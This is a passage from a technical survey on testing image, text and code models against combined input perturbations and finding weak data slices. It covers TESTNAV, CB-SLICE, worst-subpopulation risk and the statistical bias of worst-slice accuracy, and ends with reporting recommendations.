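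Tests are less likely to catch a failure that requires one particular level of each of three perturbations when each perturbation has six levels. Each test of four perturbations contains four triples of levels, so 37 tests cover at most 148 of the 864 possible triples, or 17%, and will probably miss the failure.

The guarantee also depends on what the evaluator counts as a factor. Wan and Wang discuss this in *M3-Test*, which pairs 20 versions of a photograph with 20 versions of a question. If "photograph version" and "question version" are the two factors, covering all pairs means running all 400 combinations. If the kind of change (five values) and its strength (four values) are instead separate factors for both the photograph and the question, 25 tests can cover every pair. Those tests include every kind of photograph change with every kind of question change, but they may never combine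 the strongest blur with the most severe typing errors. Questions that failed any combination failed about seven of the 400 on average. A random set of 25 tests would include at least one of those seven failures only about 36% of the time.

When a test fails, the array doesn't identify which combination caused the failure, because a test with four active perturbations contains six pairs and four triples. The evaluator has to switch the perturbations off one at a time and see when the right answer returns.

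### Searching for damaging settings with TESTNAV

*TESTNAV* looks for settings that lower a model's performance a lot while changing the inputs little. It uses the results so far to choose the next settings, whereas a covering array fixes its tests in advance.

For each setting, the method records the drop in performance and how similar the changed inputs are to the originals. One setting *dominates* another if its drop and similarity are both at least as large and one of them is larger. For example, a setting that lowers accuracy by 20 points at a similarity of 0.8 dominates one that lowers it by 15 points at 0.7, but not one that lowers it by 30 points at 0.5. The settings that no other setting dominates form the *Pareto front*, and the aim is to find all of them.

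The search uses an existing evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 110 random settings, then creates new ones by mixing the levels of two settings and altering some of them slightly. After testing these, it keeps the 110 best by dominance and repeats. When it can't keep all the equally ranked settings, it keeps those in less crowded parts of the front, which stops the search from settling on one kind of trade-off.

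The paper has four benchmarks, each with four perturbations at six levels:

- Tiny-ImageNet has 10,000 small photographs, with speckle noise, glass blur, brightness changes and pixelation.
- QQP has 1,000 pairs of questions that a model marks as equivalent or not, with synonyms, typing errors, contractions and punctuation changes.
- HumanEval and MBPP have 164 and 974 programming problems, with mistyped letters, changed capitals, extra or missing spaces, and extra line breaks.

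The models all date from 2022 or earlier. The researchers ran all 1,296 settings on each benchmark to find the true front, then measured how quickly each search method found it. Each score below is the share of the front found, averaged over the whole search, so a random order scores about 0.5. Greedy search moves to the best neighbouring setting, and the genetic algorithm evolves settings as *TESTNAV* does. Both methods rank each setting by the lower of its two measures.

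| Benchmark and similarity score | TESTNAV | Greedy search | Genetic algorithm | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, SSIM | 0.704 | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, KID | 0.686 | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| QQP, chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.693 | 0.526 |
| QQP, BERTScore | 0.651 | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.502 |
| HumanEval, BERTScore | 0.730 | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
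| MBPP, chrF | 0.697 | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
| MBPP, BERTScore | 0.690 | 0.751 | 0.631 | 0.490 |

*TESTNAV* has the highest score in three rows, and a simpler method beats it in the other five. Its headline gain is in finding the complete front, which it did up to 2.15 times faster than the other methods that also found it. But it had to test between 35.8% and 89.3% of the settings to do so, or about 460 to 1,160 of them, and at the upper end that saves little over testing them all.

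These results probably overstate how well the method works. Its developers chose its population size and other parameters from 64 options by checking which best recovered the true fronts on the same four benchmarks. A user with ten perturbations would have no known front to tune against. The method was also not compared with a covering array, which would have used 37 settings but has a different goal.

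The fronts themselves are more informative about combinations. Across the eight rows they contain 170 settings, of which 30 apply one perturbation, 62 apply two, 56 apply three and 22 apply all four. So nearly half of the trade-offs an evaluator might want to inspect involve three or more perturbations. This doesn't prove that the perturbations interact, because *TESTNAV* records the average performance in each setting but not which items fail.

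### Combinations that erase the evidence

Suppose two species of gull differ in leg colour and bill shape. A black-and-white photograph still shows bill shape, and a blurred colour photograph still shows leg colour, but a blurred black-and-white photograph shows neither. Even a perfect classifier would pass both single tests and fail the combined one. The paired record would then list an emergent failure caused by missing information in the photograph, not by a fault in the model.

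Searching for the worst setting makes this problem more likely, since the quickest way to make a model fail is to destroy the input. When *TESTNAV* searched for damage alone, it mostly tested heavily degraded inputs, and scores for recovering the front fell to between 0.185 and 0.384, well below the score for a random order.

Similarity scores are the safeguard that needs the fewest resources. SSIM compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images, and chrF counts the short runs of characters that two texts share. BERTScore compares texts using a language model's internal representations of their words. KID compares two collections of images, so it cannot identify a single ruined image.

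All of these scores measure resemblance, not whether the problem can still be solved. Changing "<" to ">" in a programming problem leaves chrF almost at its maximum but can reverse the right answer. Inverting an image's colours lowers SSIM a lot but destroys no information. The choice of score also affects which settings look worth testing. On Tiny-ImageNet, the SSIM and KID fronts each have 27 settings, but 6 of the SSIM settings apply three or more perturbations, compared with 16 of the KID settings.

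A Pareto front doesn't show where inputs stop being valid, either. The most damaging setting is always on the front, however illegible its inputs are, because no other setting does more damage. Much of the benefit still comes from the similarity score. A search that only maximized similarity scored between 0.612 and 0.771. *TESTNAV* never exceeded 0.730, so the similarity-only search must have beaten it at least once.

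Human checks come closer to answering the real question, provided that people see the combined version, which Hu and colleagues' participants did not. It is also better to show people only the altered version and ask for the answer, because someone who sees the original beside it may recognize a bird that nobody could identify from the altered photograph alone.

When failures are rare, a random sample of valid items is weak evidence that the failures aren't due to invalid items. If annotators check 300 items and find none invalid, up to about 1% of all items could still be invalid, at 95% confidence. Wan and Wang found no invalid items in a sample of this size, but their models failed at most 1% of the combined tests, so invalid items could in principle account for all of those failures. Their manual review of the failures is therefore much stronger evidence. Reviewing some passes would also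 help, because a model can guess the right answer to an unsolvable item.

A solvability test requires a demonstration that a person or machine can still do the task. For a robot, this could be a recording of someone completing the task by remote control, which LIBERO-Pro2.0's combined tasks lack. If an edit is reversible, such as a rotation, a program can undo it and recover the original exactly. For multiple-choice questions, evaluators can check whether any of several models answers correctly, but lucky guesses weaken this evidence. If five models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 76% of the time.

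If any solver answers an item correctly, the item is solvable, barring a lucky guess, but an item that solvers fail may still be solvable. It therefore makes sense to filter with similarity scores first, then try solvers, and have people check only the combined items that every solver fails.

### Finding slices in existing data

Evaluators often have an existing test set, with no perturbations to control. *Slice discovery* is the search for subsets of such data on which a model makes similar mistakes.

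Domino, a method from 2022, uses CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers in a space that also contains text. It groups images with similar content and similar mispredictions, then looks for phrases close to each group in that space. The phrases may be wrong because they come from CLIP, not the model under test. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Domino's explanation for one group of misclassified women was "man".

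CB-SLICE, by Konforti and colleagues, avoids a separate describing model by using a *concept bottleneck model*, a network that first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE takes the validation examples that the network misclassified and works in three steps.

It begins by measuring how much each concept matters to the mistakes. If $\hat c_i$ is the probability the network gives to concept $i$ and $\hat y$ is its label prediction, the score is

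$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y),$$

where $\hat y_{c_i=1}$ is the prediction after forcing the concept to be present, $\hat y_{c_i=0}$ is the prediction after forcing it to be absent, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two predictions are. CB-SLICE keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts for each class. Next, it clusters the misclassified examples so that members of a slice share both their true concepts and the concepts the network predicted. Finally, it describes each slice by the concepts that would do most to move an example out of it.

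To test the method, Konforti and colleagues used datasets with known failing groups. They matched each group to the discovered slice that fitted it best, then measured the share of that slice that belonged to the group, both among its ten most typical members and overall. Both methods in this table analysed the same kind of concept model:

| Dataset | Domino, top ten | CB-SLICE, top ten | Domino, whole slice | CB-SLICE, whole slice |
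|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62% | 83% | 24% | 76% |
| CelebA | 64% | 84% | 53% | 66% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 86% | 91% | 40% | 86% |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 41% | 100% | 2% | 95% |

CB-SLICE sorts only the mistakes, while Domino sorts all the examples. This makes the failing groups easier for CB-SLICE to find. On Waterbirds, the two failing groups make up 199 of the 3,696 validation photographs, or 5%, but a much larger share of the mistakes. Konforti and colleagues think this probably explains CB-SLICE's advantage over Domino. Running Domino on the mistakes alone would show how much of that advantage remains.

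In one of the discovered slices, a combination of two factors led the network to misclassify some landbirds as waterbirds: it wrongly predicted "medium size", and the background was a lake. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, and the share is close to 100% when the background is a lake. The network classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone was not enough to cause the error, and the combination would not be visible in the usual four Waterbirds groups.

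The method needs labels for the relevant concepts, so it cannot name a nuisance factor that nobody listed. It also explains the mistakes of the concept model, so its explanations apply to an ordinary deployed network only if the two models fail in the same way.

### Slices that appear by chance

Any search through enough subsets will find some with high error. With 20 two-valued attributes, there are 9,120 slices that fix three of them. In a test set of 400 photographs, each slice contains about 50. If a classifier is right 90% of the time regardless of the attributes, about 29 of the slices will have an accuracy of 76% or less by chance, and a developer could easily invent an explanation for any of them.

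The matching step in benchmarks like Konforti and colleagues' also inflates scores by chance. Suppose that 30% of a model's mistakes come from a known group and a method sorts the mistakes into ten slices at random. On average, 53% of the top ten mistakes in the best slice would still come from that group. On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE used ten slices and Domino used four, so CB-SLICE had more chances of a lucky match. But its scores are too far above 53% for chance to be a plausible explanation.

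*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a high error rate in a subgroup can come from noisy grouping or from a vision-language model wrongly assigning images to it. The method starts from a written hypothesis, such as "bicycle at night", and uses a model to score how well each object fits it. It keeps the hypothesis only if errors become more common as the fit improves. This extra requirement is sensible, but the standard version of the test takes the steepest slope from many short stretches of the data, some with as few as five objects. The maximum of many noisy slopes tends to be high even when there is no trend. The paper's alternative, a rank correlation over the data that must also be statistically significant, is less prone to this problem.

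Checking discovered slices by hand takes a lot of time. For the benchmark that accompanies the method, annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors in about 12,000 images to 42 hypotheses.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

An evaluator can also set a minimum size instead of listing slices, as Li, Namkoong and Xia propose. Let $\mu(Z)$ be the model's expected loss for inputs with attributes $Z$, and let $\mathcal Q_\alpha$ contain every subpopulation defined through $Z$ that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. Then

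$$W_\alpha=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q_\alpha}\mathbb E_{Q}[\mu(Z)]=\inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb E\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\right\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first expression ranges over infinitely many subpopulations. The second requires only a search for one number, the cut-off $\eta$ that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest.

Suppose ten combinations of conditions are equally common. The error rate is 2% on six of them, 5% on two, 10% on one and 30% on the last. For $\alpha$ = 20%, we can use a cut-off of 10%. Only the last combination, which makes up a tenth of the data, exceeds the cut-off, and it does so by 20 percentage points. So $W_\alpha$ = 10% + (0.1 × 20%)/0.2 = 20%, which is the average error rate of the two worst combinations.

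We can observe whether the model was right on each item, but not $\mu(Z)$. Averaging the worst raw outcomes would only pick out the model's mistakes, so Li, Namkoong and Xia split the data in two. They train a second model on one half to predict the loss from the attributes, then apply the formula to its predictions on the other half. They then swap the halves and average the results.

One test of this approach used satellite images, where the task is to recognize 62 kinds of building and land use. Accuracy was similar across regions and across years, but it varied substantially across combinations of the two. On images from 2002 to 2013, DenseNet, a standard network, trained with a method called IRM, had the lowest average loss of the four models compared, at 2.44. A version of CLIP had an average loss of 2.78 but did better on the worst-case measure. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP had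 the lower loss, 2.84 against 2.94, and in Africa its loss was 3.08 against 4.46. The model that did better on the worst-case measure therefore also did better on the later data, though a comparison of four models is a small test.

A second model that is too smooth understates the worst case, because it spreads a sharp failure over neighbouring combinations. The minimum size can also hide much of a failure. For the duck classifier, whose failing combination makes up 0.1% of photographs, the worst-case error at $\alpha$ = 5% is only 4%. Lowering $\alpha$ would expose more of the failure, but the guaranteed precision of the estimate gets worse in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

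### Why the lowest score is too low

Imagine a classifier with no weak slice at all. Its true accuracy is 90% on each of 50 slices that do not overlap, and the evaluator tests 50 photographs from each. The number of mistakes in a slice follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 5. If $F(k)$ is the probability of at most $k$ mistakes in one slice, the expected number in the worst slice is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{49}\left(1-F(k)^{50}\right)\approx 10.25.$$

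For 50 slices with identical true accuracy, the expected minimum measured accuracy is 79.5%, more than ten points below their true accuracy. About 80% of the time, the lowest measured accuracy will fall between 78% and 82%. This gap is due to chance, so an evaluator who reported the minimum as worst-slice accuracy would be understating it.

The bias is larger when there are more slices or fewer photographs in each. With 10 slices of 50 photographs, the expected minimum is 83.1%. With 50 slices of 500, it is about 87%. Two models with equal accuracy on every slice can therefore have quite different worst-slice scores if their evaluators used different numbers of slices or photographs per slice.

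Ordinary confidence intervals do not correct for selecting the worst slice after seeing the results. For a single slice chosen in advance, 45 right answers out of 50 give an exact 95% interval of 78.2% to 96.7%, which is wide but valid. If the evaluator instead picks the worst of all 50 slices and it has 40 right answers, the ordinary interval runs from 66.3% to just under 90%, so it excludes the true value of 90%. In this example, the worst slice has 40 or fewer right answers 71% of the time, and each time the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model has a weak slice.

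### Confirming the result on new data

The simplest remedy is to choose the worst slice on one set of data and measure it on another. In the example, 50 new photographs from the chosen slice would have an expected accuracy of 90%, and the ordinary interval would be valid because the choice did not depend on them. When the tests are perturbations, new data can be easy to get, since the evaluator only has to apply the chosen setting to photographs not used in the search.

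The new score estimates the accuracy of the slice that the evaluator chose, which may not be the true worst one. If $A_s$ is the true accuracy on slice $s$, $\hat A_s$ the measured accuracy and $\hat s$ the chosen slice, then

$$\mathbb E\big[\min_s \hat A_s\big]\;\le\;\min_s A_s\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[A_{\hat s}\big].$$

On average, the original minimum is too low and the held-out score is too high, so the true worst-slice accuracy lies between their expected values. Reporting both is more useful than reporting either alone.

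Splitting existing data makes the estimate less precise. If only 25 of a slice's 50 photographs are left for confirmation, the standard error at 90% accuracy is 6 percentage points instead of 4.2. An intersection with a dozen photographs is too small to split, so the evaluator has to collect more.

### Simultaneous intervals and pooling

*Simultaneous intervals* use all the data and are each widened so that all of them are likely to contain their true values at once. If 50 independent intervals each have a 95% chance of containing the true value, the chance that all of them do is only 7.7%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of any miss equally among the slices, so each of the 50 intervals has a confidence level of 99.9%. The correction is still valid when slices overlap, though the intervals can then be wider than necessary.

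With this correction, the interval for the slice with 40 right answers runs from 56.8% to 94.2%. It now includes 90%, so the slice is no longer falsely flagged. The correction also reduces power. The interval excludes 90% only if a slice scores 72% or lower, and a slice whose true accuracy is 80% would do that only about 11% of the time. Detecting such a slice with 80% probability would take about 175 photographs from each slice. Finding no significantly weak slice among small slices is therefore little evidence that none exists.

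*Pooling* improves the estimates themselves by using the other slices. The spread in measured accuracy comes partly from real differences and partly from chance. If the real variance between slices is $\tau^2$, the sampling variance is $\sigma^2$ and the average over slices is $\bar A$, the pooled estimate is

$$\tilde A_s=\bar A+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat A_s-\bar A).$$

At 90% accuracy with 50 photographs per slice, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If the standard deviation of the slices' scores is about the same, the scores show no sign of real differences, and the formula moves every estimate to about 90%. If it is 6 points, half the variance comes from real differences, and a slice that scored 80% gets an estimate of 85%.

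Pooling works well when slices differ moderately, but badly when one slice is unlike the rest, as a failing combination is. Suppose 49 slices have a true accuracy of 90% and one has 50%. If that slice scores 50% in the test, its pooled estimate will typically be nearly 65%. Another version of pooling predicts each intersection's score from its separate factors, such as lawn, dusk and blur, and pulls the measured score towards that prediction. This needs less data if the factors' effects add up, but it would also shrink a real interaction. Reports should therefore show the raw counts alongside pooled estimates.

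### What to report

A report of a worst-case figure should list the slices or settings behind it, including those that the evaluator searched and discarded, and state whether the evaluator fixed the set before looking at the results. It should also give the number of items in each slice and, where known, the slice's share of real use. Without the item counts, readers cannot judge how much of a low score is due to chance.

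The intervals for the chosen slice should account for how it was selected, or the report should give a held-out score for that slice. For combined perturbations, the evaluator should publish average accuracies along with each item's result under no perturbation, each perturbation alone, and the combination, or at least the numbers of emergent failures and compensated successes. If the model's answers vary between identical runs, the evaluator should also publish results from repeat runs. The validity check has to cover the combined inputs, and the report should state how many were checked, by what method, and how many were unsolvable.

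An adequate report on the bird classifier could fit in a few sentences. The evaluator fixed 16 groups in advance and tested 200 photographs in each. Accuracy was lowest on blurred photographs of ducks on lawns at dusk, at 81%, with a simultaneous 95% interval of about 71% to 88%. The classifier got 38 of these photographs wrong, including 29 that it had got right under each change alone. It got another 4 wrong under a single change but right under the combination. People who saw only the combined versions identified the bird in 197 of the 200.
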